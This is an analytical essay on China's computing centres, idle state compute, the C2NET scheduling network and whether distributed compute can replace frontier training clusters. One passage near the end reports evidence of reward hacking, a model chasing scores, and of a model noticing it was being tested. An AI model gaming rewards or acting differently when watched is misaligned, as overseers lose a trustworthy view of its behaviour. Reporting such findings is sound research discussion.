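Owners of idle chips have a strong incentive to look for customers. According to 科技四少, one centre with about 1,000 cards costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run, fills less than half its racks and uses under 30% of the servers in them. But joining a platform may not bring in enough work to cover such costs.

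Many local governments built computing centres for reasons other than serving customers. 赛格大道 writes that officials had targets for investment, racks and PFLOPS, whereas companies care about card-hours, occupied racks and the cost of running models. A county can meet its officials' targets before its centre has any customers. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, at one point planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre.

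Reuters reviewed government procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centres rose from just over 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments had expected state bodies to buy the capacity. Officials and companies cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023.

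The owners of the best chips have less need for an outside platform. The three big telecom companies and Alibaba Cloud already schedule work among their own centres, as 郭 notes, and internet companies can fill their clusters with their own work. A shared network will therefore probably receive mostly capacity that owners couldn't use or sell themselves. Customers who have a bad experience with slow chips will be less willing to try the network again.

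Sharing the revenue is another problem. Suppose a busy centre in Shanghai could pass a 10,000-yuan job to an idle one in Gansu. The Gansu centre might accept much less, since its chips would otherwise earn nothing. But the Shanghai centre risks losing the customer for good and will want compensation. The network operator and the scheduling platform also expect payment. If the four can't agree on a split, the Shanghai centre may prefer to make the customer wait.

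Zhang Huawei of China Mobile said in People's Daily that the network's open questions include revenue sharing and the need for a single scheduling authority. A more basic gap, according to Economic Daily's November article, is that separate owners have no trusted system for measuring the computing they provide to each other or settling the bills.

Official views on whether a single authority should schedule computing jobs have varied. In 2025 Chen Yili, a deputy chief engineer at CAICT, told a conference that "everything will be handed over to our cloud" for scheduling. A year later the NDRC said that market forces would play the decisive role. A market can work without a single scheduler, but it needs measurements and payment rules that everyone accepts. Without them, even a central authority that could order a centre to run a job could not easily work out what the centre was owed.

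Customers have their own reasons to keep computing work in-house. In their white paper, 侯 and colleagues report that companies are afraid to send important business data over the internet, find transfers slow and worry that cloud providers will look at their data. Many prefer to buy a machine for their own premises. 侯 and colleagues also complain that companies know little about the public computing capacity the state has built, and make little use of it.

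Purple Mountain's approach is to keep a machine on the customer's premises and send work elsewhere only when that machine is full. At a transport planning company, 100 simultaneous requests for reports took more than 300 seconds each on the local machine alone and about 75 seconds each with help from outside centres. The laboratory also proposes safeguards for the data it sends out, but these don't help a company whose data cannot legally leave its premises or province.

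Idle capacity is also scattered across servers. If a centre has 125 servers of eight cards each and small customers have rented five cards in every server, 375 cards are free, but a job that needs all eight cards in one server can't start. The centre could free whole servers by moving existing customers onto fewer of them, but this might interrupt their work.

Reliable service requires engineers as well as working hardware. 郭 compares many centres to property developers because they build a server hall and wait for tenants. Customers increasingly want someone to tune their programs, fix faults and deliver a result. A centre with few engineers can offer a low price per card-hour and still be expensive to use if jobs keep failing.

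### Vouchers, prices and building rules

The most common official remedy is the computing voucher, a subsidy that customers can spend on computing. 廉 (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for them. The city has about 125,000 PFLOPS of computing power, 96% of it intelligent computing.

Vouchers on this scale can help start-ups, but they are too small to fill a city's data centres. Fang's company charges 18 yuan for roughly an hour of an A100's rated output. At that price, 50 million yuan would pay for about 317 A100s for a year, or less than 0.1% of Hohhot's intelligent computing capacity. Even at a tenth of the price, the vouchers would cover less than 1%. They could cover more if customers paid part of the bill.

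Vouchers can also work against the aim of moving computing west. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer more generous support than poorer western cities, which makes the east more attractive to AI companies. The effect depends partly on whether customers can spend a voucher in another province. Subsidising users instead of builders would at least avoid paying for more empty halls. Economic Daily recommends this approach so that demand determines which centres survive.

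Charging by use may do more for small customers. Fang told China Securities Journal that some companies with irregular traffic spent only about 2 million yuan a year when they paid by use, while a conventional rental contract would have cost them tens of millions. He also cited a large manufacturer that spent 6 million yuan in its first year and 30 million in its second. Fang chose these examples to promote his own service, but they show how a lower minimum purchase can bring in customers who would otherwise buy nothing. Local governments and companies are trying similar ideas through "computing supermarkets" and token packages.

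The government has also tried to stop unnecessary construction. According to Reuters, the NDRC barred local governments in 2025 from taking part in small computing projects, and planned to require new projects to have a purchase agreement and a minimum level of utilisation. These measures should prevent some of the worst investments, but they don't help existing centres find customers.

The Strategist also reports rules that data centres should reach at least 60% utilisation and that cities whose existing centres are below 50% should not build new large ones. The effect of these rules depends on how officials measure utilisation. If they count occupied racks, an owner can pass by installing servers that nobody uses, whereas a centre that is busy all day could fail if they count achieved operations.

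## Can distributed state compute replace concentrated frontier clusters?

Distributed state compute can replace concentrated clusters for most kinds of AI work. A platform that sends whole jobs to centres with idle chips is enough for serving a model to users, adapting one to a company's data or running many small experiments. It is not enough for training leading AI models from scratch, which developers do on very large frontier clusters, where thousands of closely connected chips exchange results at every step.

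| Work | How often the chips communicate | Connection that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a large model | All chips, at every step | Pooled over very fast links, or dispatchable to one large cluster |
| Reinforcement learning | Training chips at every step; chips that produce answers, about once a round | Dispatchable, with one large cluster for the training |
| Serving models to users | Constantly within each copy of the model; copies work alone | Dispatchable |
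| Small experiments and fine-tuning | Only within each job | Dispatchable |
| Large scientific simulations | All processors, at every time step | Dispatchable to one supercomputer |
| Screening many separate cases | Rarely | Dispatchable |

Monitoring alone is not enough for any of them, because the user needs a centre that will accept the job.

### Pretraining and the national total

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. A pretraining run of 10^26 operations is a useful reference point for scale. California and New York use that number to define the frontier models their AI laws cover, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and in December 2026 the American developer Anthropic compared its own models with it.

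In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote in the same post that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less.

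On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more.

China has far more capacity than such a run needs. The official total for June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOPS, and Xinhua gives the number format as FP16. If every one of those chips could work on one run at its full rated speed, the run would take:

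10^26 ÷ (2.185 × 10^21) ≈ 45,800 seconds, or 12.7 hours

No real system could do this. A more realistic calculation uses 1% of the capacity at 40% efficiency:

10^26 ÷ (2.185 × 10^21 × 0.01 × 0.4) ≈ 11.4 million seconds, or 132 days

The 40% is reasonable for one well-run cluster. In a November 2025 report on AI computing centres, CAICT considers 40% to 50% of the chips' maximum speed a good result in training.

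The total had grown to 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), which doesn't give the number format. If that is also FP16, 1% of it could finish the run in 112 days. Three months of construction would then have cut the estimate by about 20 days without any improvement in how the centres work together.

A run of this size is therefore limited by access to enough compatible chips that are free at the same time and share a fast network, not by the national total. One percent of June's capacity could be 219 centres with 100 PFLOPS each, or seven clusters of 10,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's A100. The two have the same total rating, but a developer would prefer the seven clusters, and would prefer a single cluster of the same total capacity even more.

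These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. Developers can use 8-bit arithmetic for part of a training run, and some chips can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Only a cluster of such chips could beat the times above.

### Large clusters in China and abroad

Huanqiu, citing the National Data Administration, reports that China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025. If each had exactly 10,000 chips as fast as an A100, together they would have provided about 8% of the country's 1,590 EFLOPS. The real share was probably higher, because some clusters are much larger and have faster chips.

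A new cluster in Shenzhen shows how much computing capacity one site can provide. Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) puts its capacity at 11,000 PFLOPS and describes it as the first cluster of more than 10,000 cards to use Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Together with an earlier phase, the site has 14,000 PFLOPS. According to CAICT, China Mobile's 6.93 EFLOPS cluster in Harbin is the largest single cluster operated by any telecom company in the world.

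The table shows how long training would take at 40% efficiency, assuming that all the ratings are for 16-bit numbers.

| Machines | Rated capacity | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One centre with 100 PFLOPS | 0.1 EFLOPS | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 chips as fast as an A100 | 3.1 EFLOPS | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| China Mobile, Harbin (CAICT) | 6.9 EFLOPS | 42 days | 1.1 years |
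| Shenzhen, both phases (Global Times) | 14 EFLOPS | 21 days | 207 days |
| 1% of national capacity in June 2026 | 21.9 EFLOPS | 13 days | 132 days |

A single Chinese site can therefore complete a run of 10^25 operations in about three weeks already. A run of 10^26 would take it most of a year, which is slow for a developer whose rivals release new models every few months.

Sugon's clusters are larger. The one in Zhengzhou has 60,000 AI processors, and Ma reports that they communicate over scaleFabric, which Sugon calls China's first home-grown RDMA network. Sugon's Dawning 8000 has 100,000 cards. China Daily does not give their speed, but if they matched the A100, the machine could complete 10^26 operations in about 93 days at 40% efficiency. If the cards were half as fast, it would take about half a year.

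Huawei showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD at the same Shanghai conference as the Dawning 8000. It is a "supernode", a group of chips that communicate directly, as if they were all in one server. An earlier Huawei supernode joins 384 cards, and CAICT reports that it raised the bandwidth between servers 15-fold. Zhou Tao, who runs Lenovo's server business in China, told China Daily that his company's supernodes are over 30% more efficient than ordinary servers, though Lenovo has an interest in selling them. Chinese manufacturers are putting a lot of work into bringing chips closer together because this makes them better at training large models.

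The largest foreign sites are bigger still. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment in September. An eight-chip Nvidia H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so that much power could run about 750,000 H100s, with a combined rating of about 750 EFLOPS. This rough estimate is probably low, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

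On that estimate, one American site has about a third as much computing power as all of China had in June by official count. If all of it could work on one model at 40% efficiency, it would complete 10^26 operations in about four days.

The gap may be widening, because the record for computing capacity at one data centre has been growing faster than China's national total. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. China's total would double in about eight months at its growth rate for the year to June 2026, and in about nine at its rate for the year to September.

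National totals are also a poor guide to what American developers can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together use less than half of the world's AI computing. Their advantage comes from large amounts of matching hardware under one owner's control.

### Where leading Chinese models are trained

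CAICT names the machines behind several leading Chinese models, and each is a large cluster under one company's control:

- Alibaba pretrained Qwen3, which has 235 billion parameters, on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs in its own cloud. The training text came to 36 trillion tokens.
- China Telecom developed its trillion-parameter Xingchen models with a pool of 10,000 Chinese-made cards in Lingang, Shanghai.
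- China Mobile trained its 200-billion-parameter Jiutian model on 15 trillion tokens, using a Chinese-made cluster of about 10,000 cards.

CAICT does not connect any of these models with C2NET. Peng Cheng Laboratory also trained its own large language model, Pangu, on one machine, Cloud Brain II. There is no public evidence that anyone has pretrained a leading Chinese model over C2NET, although private developers don't always disclose where they train.

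The Jiutian figures show why one cluster was enough. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For Jiutian that is about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which a cluster like the one in Harbin could complete in 75 days at 40% efficiency. The run would be shorter if Jiutian, like many recent models, uses only some of its parameters for each token.

C2NET could still help to train a large model by sending the whole job to one large member centre, though the training would then run on a concentrated cluster rather than on chips pooled from different centres. The best candidate is Cloud Brain III, which is due to become a core node. With 10,000 PFLOPS, it could complete 10^25 operations in 29 days at 40% efficiency.

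### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits distributed computing better than pretraining does, and developers now get much of their progress from it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's data shows that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and its older GPT-4o 127, although their pretraining results were almost the same.

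As the StreamRL test showed, one data centre can train the model while different chips in another produce the answers it learns from. The second centre still needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, so storing it would take 32 cards with 64 gigabytes each, and running it would take more. Sending the model to the second centre takes 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, or under three at 100 Gbit/s. A centre with a few dozen good cards and a fast link could therefore take part, but a few dozen old cards would not be enough.

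The developer would also have to put its newest model on other companies' machines every few minutes or hours. This is much riskier than sending out a dataset once, because an operator that copied the model would have the developer's most valuable product. Chinese companies that publish their models have less to lose, though they might still not want a rival to see a model before its release.

Ordinary dispatching is nearly enough for this work. The scheduler would also have to start jobs at two or more centres at the same time and reserve the link between them, but it would not have to split a single training step across different kinds of chips.

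### Serving models, fine-tuning and small experiments

Serving a model to users is easy to divide among centres because each copy can answer requests alone. CAICT considers a centre with around 100 PFLOPS big enough for this and for training or adapting models with up to tens of billions of parameters. A centre of that size is equivalent to about 320 A100s, and many local governments have already built one.

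Mixed chips are less of a problem when each centre runs its own copies of a model. China Mobile's Shandong subsidiary pools 1,024 cards from two generations of one maker's chips to serve models. CAICT also describes a county centre in Lichuan, in Hubei province, that offered models from DeepSeek and another Chinese developer. Customers took more than 80% of its capacity within three months. CAICT does not explain how it measured this, but the example shows that a small centre can find customers if it offers a model they want.

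Distance between hubs sets some limits because it adds delay. CAICT gives typical delay requirements of 50 milliseconds for text chat and customer service, 100 for conversations with robots and 200 for generating pictures. A 20-millisecond delay between hubs leaves 30 milliseconds of the text chat allowance, or only 10 if the figure covers one direction. Many chat services tolerate longer delays in practice.

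For the largest models, this work requires tighter connections between chips than it used to. A model that needs dozens of chips runs faster when they are in one supernode. China Telecom's Guangdong subsidiary tuned a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for an Ascend supernode and increased output per card by 2.5 to 4.3 times. A network can spread copies of such a model across the country, but each copy needs a good cluster and engineers who know its chips.

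Small experiments are even easier to spread out. Suppose a research group wants to run 1,000 experiments of 10^21 operations each. A 100-PFLOPS centre could finish one in about seven hours at 40% efficiency, so 100 such centres could finish them all in about three days without exchanging anything. A single run of 10^26 operations would take the same centres 289 days, even if combining them caused no further loss of efficiency.

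Large AI developers use much of their computing for experiments. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI development, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A network that handled thousands of small jobs well could help Chinese researchers find better methods, but they would still need a large cluster to check that a promising method worked at full size. They would also have to run competing versions on the same kind of chip for a fair comparison.

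Most of the training that ordinary customers need is fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task. CAICT puts its share at 90% of training jobs by type of use. Some city platforms already sell computing for this work from several centres. Wuxi's platform connects 20 centres with a total of 3,555 PFLOPS, including 524 PFLOPS outside the city. When CAICT described the platform, it had served 17 companies and sold about 24 million yuan of computing, so the method works, but on a small scale.

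### Scientific computing

Scientific work includes some of the most tightly connected computing jobs and some of the most loosely connected. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes a supercomputer in Shenzhen that runs both kinds. LineShine has more than 22,000 nodes, each with two processors, and draws about 42 megawatts. It reached 2.198 EFLOPS on the standard 64-bit supercomputing test, compared with 1.809 for El Capitan in the United States.

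Many of LineShine's programs simulate a physical system, such as the atmosphere, by dividing it into pieces. Each processor needs data from the neighbouring pieces before it can calculate the next moment. One hop in LineShine's network takes about 1 microsecond, while communication between distant hubs takes up to 20 milliseconds, almost 19,000 times as long.

Bandwidth is an equally serious obstacle. One half of LineShine can send the other half at least 3,500 terabits a second (Tbit/s), over 1,000 times the capacity of the 3.2 Tbit/s link in China Telecom's 500-kilometre training trial. Splitting one of these simulations between two cities would leave most of the processors waiting for data.

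Moving data is hard even within one site. LineShine reached about 22 PFLOPS on a second test, HPCG, which depends heavily on memory and communication. That was 1% of its result on the first test. A weather model ran at 65.8% efficiency on 20,000 nodes. Dongarra argues that such machines should be judged by the useful science they produce instead of their peak speed, a standard that also suits computing networks.

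LineShine has also screened 10 trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours. The program used AI to search the candidates quickly and periodically checked the results with slower physical simulations. Its scheduler let the two parts run without waiting for each other. LineShine did this at one site, but several centres could share such a search because most compounds can be screened independently.

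### The case for substitution

The argument that scattered centres could replace large clusters draws on the work of several people, most of whom would not make so strong a claim. Its best technical support is the 12-billion-parameter model that Google's researchers trained across four regions. If local-step methods also work for models 50 times as large, there is much less need for one enormous cluster.

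The main counterargument is that nobody has published such a result for a frontier model, and that results on three mismatched supercomputers were much worse.

According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Kaplan believes that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one run, because algorithms are improving quickly. backslashN worries that this could weaken arms-control proposals that rely on monitoring the largest clusters, since dangerous models might need much less hardware than the proposals' designers assumed. If Kaplan is right, more groups of centres could reach the scale needed for frontier training.

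But smaller runs also fit more easily into one cluster. A developer that needs 10^25 operations can rent the Shenzhen site for three weeks instead of combining centres. As the compute needed for a given level of ability falls, the network therefore becomes less necessary for pretraining, even though distributed pretraining becomes more feasible.

Chinese developers may also need more computing than Anthropic to train an equally good model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A competitor that needed three times as many operations would take 397 days instead of 132 on 1% of China's June capacity.

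Supporters can also point to the growth of work that is easy to distribute. Epoch AI reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them, and reinforcement learning is taking up more of each model's development. On this view, pretraining will become a small enough share of total compute that a country can do well with a few large clusters and many ordinary centres.

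This is the most convincing part of the case, but pretraining is still necessary. Kaplan also warns against using more reinforcement learning to make up for a weaker base model. One badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers want. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated tests, with average scores for bad behaviour falling from 3.19 to 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because the strongest of the four was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

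The last major argument for linking centres is power. CAICT expects some developers to outgrow the space and electricity at a single site, and sees links between centres as a way round this. The argument is strong in the United States, where developers want sites that use as much power as a large city. It is weaker in China, at least for now, because good chips are scarcer there than electricity, and spreading chips over more sites does not increase their supply.

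### The case against

CAICT takes the opposite view for the largest models. It says pretraining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs a high-end cluster with about 10,000 cards and capacity measured in EFLOPS. Purple Mountain's engineers likewise expect developers of such models to prefer one site or a few nearby ones.

A developer could offset the loss of speed by using more chips, which weakens that objection to distributed training. If the 132-day run lost 5% to distance, as in the best trials over fast links, and 22.5% to mixing four kinds of chip, as in the H2 test, it would take about 180 days. Using 1.36% of national capacity instead of 1% would bring it back to 132. That would be expensive, but a government that badly wanted the model could pay for it. Slow links are a harder problem because local-step training can produce a worse model, and extra chips may not fix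 that.

Using mixed chips also takes more engineering time. Gao Linli, a senior vice-president at the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, told China Daily that making developers adapt to each vendor's tools is too expensive. She wants one set of code to run on all Chinese hardware. Until that exists, a developer that trains on four makers' chips needs experts in all four. Moore Threads has an interest in this, since common code would help it win customers from Huawei, but other developers' experience supports her point.

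Divided control is probably the greatest obstacle. Even a single owner has trouble keeping a large cluster running. The reported daily failure rate in the first phase of the Shenzhen cluster was low, at 0.3 per 1,000 pieces of equipment. If that rate applies to each card, a cluster of 10,000 cards would still have about three failures a day, and one of 100,000 would have about 30. A single owner can keep spare machines ready and send its own engineers to make repairs.

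Independent ownership would add a different kind of interruption. If 20 centres shared a run and each stopped once a month on average, for repairs or because an important customer needed its chips, one of them would stop about every day and a half. If all the other centres had to wait three hours each time, the run would lose about 8% of its time. Software like Decoupled DiLoCo could let the others continue, but all 20 owners would still have to be persuaded to give up their chips for months.

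A single company with several large sites avoids most of this. China Telecom owned the machines in its training trials and operated the links between them, so its engineers could choose matching chips, reserve the network and decide which job came first. The most realistic alternative to one giant cluster is therefore a few well-connected sites under one owner, which would have little in common with an open network of hundreds of centres.

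Large clusters are also more flexible, because their owners can divide them among small customers when no one needs the whole machine. Global Times reports that a cluster of more than 10,000 cards can support hundreds or even thousands of companies at once. Dividing a cluster takes a change of settings, but combining many small centres into one large cluster takes new links, new software and the agreement of every owner.

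### Using both

Official policy treats the network and large clusters as parts of the same plan. CAICT notes that an August 2025 State Council document called for both breakthroughs in very large clusters and a better national computing network. According to Ma, the government's 2026 work report made very large clusters a national priority. China is also improving the links between regions, and China Daily counts more than 70 routes for carrying computing traffic between the main hubs and other important areas.

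MIIT's list of technologies for 2026 includes both systems for scheduling across regions and a platform that can train trillion-parameter models on 10,000 cards for at least 30 days, doing useful training at least 95% of the time. With cards as fast as an A100 and 40% efficiency during the useful time, a 30-day run would complete about 3 × 10^24 operations, only 3% of 10^26, so the ministry was asking for reliability before great size. MIIT's separate interconnection plan is meant to match supply and demand across owners, chip types and regions, which is closer to dispatching work than to pooling compute.

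CAICT describes links between centres as an important supplement when one site lacks the scale or power. This view fits the evidence better than full substitution. Under this approach, the most demanding training stays in large clusters, and the network handles work that can be moved between centres.

Distributed computing and large clusters can still compete for resources. China does not have enough good chips for everyone who wants them, so a chip that a county buys for a small centre is not available for a large cluster. Money spent on connecting old centres could instead buy new machines. The two goals are easiest to reconcile for centres that already exist, because the government can no longer choose where to put their chips and can only try to get more use out of them.

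The network could also free capacity in the large clusters by moving small jobs elsewhere. Suppose small jobs take up 30% of the Shenzhen site's 14,000 PFLOPS. A training run of 10^25 operations on the remaining capacity would take 30 days at 40% efficiency. If a scheduler moved the small jobs to other centres, the run could use the whole site and finish in 21 days. This would work only if the small customers accepted another centre's chips and the site's owner earned at least as much from the large run as from the small jobs.
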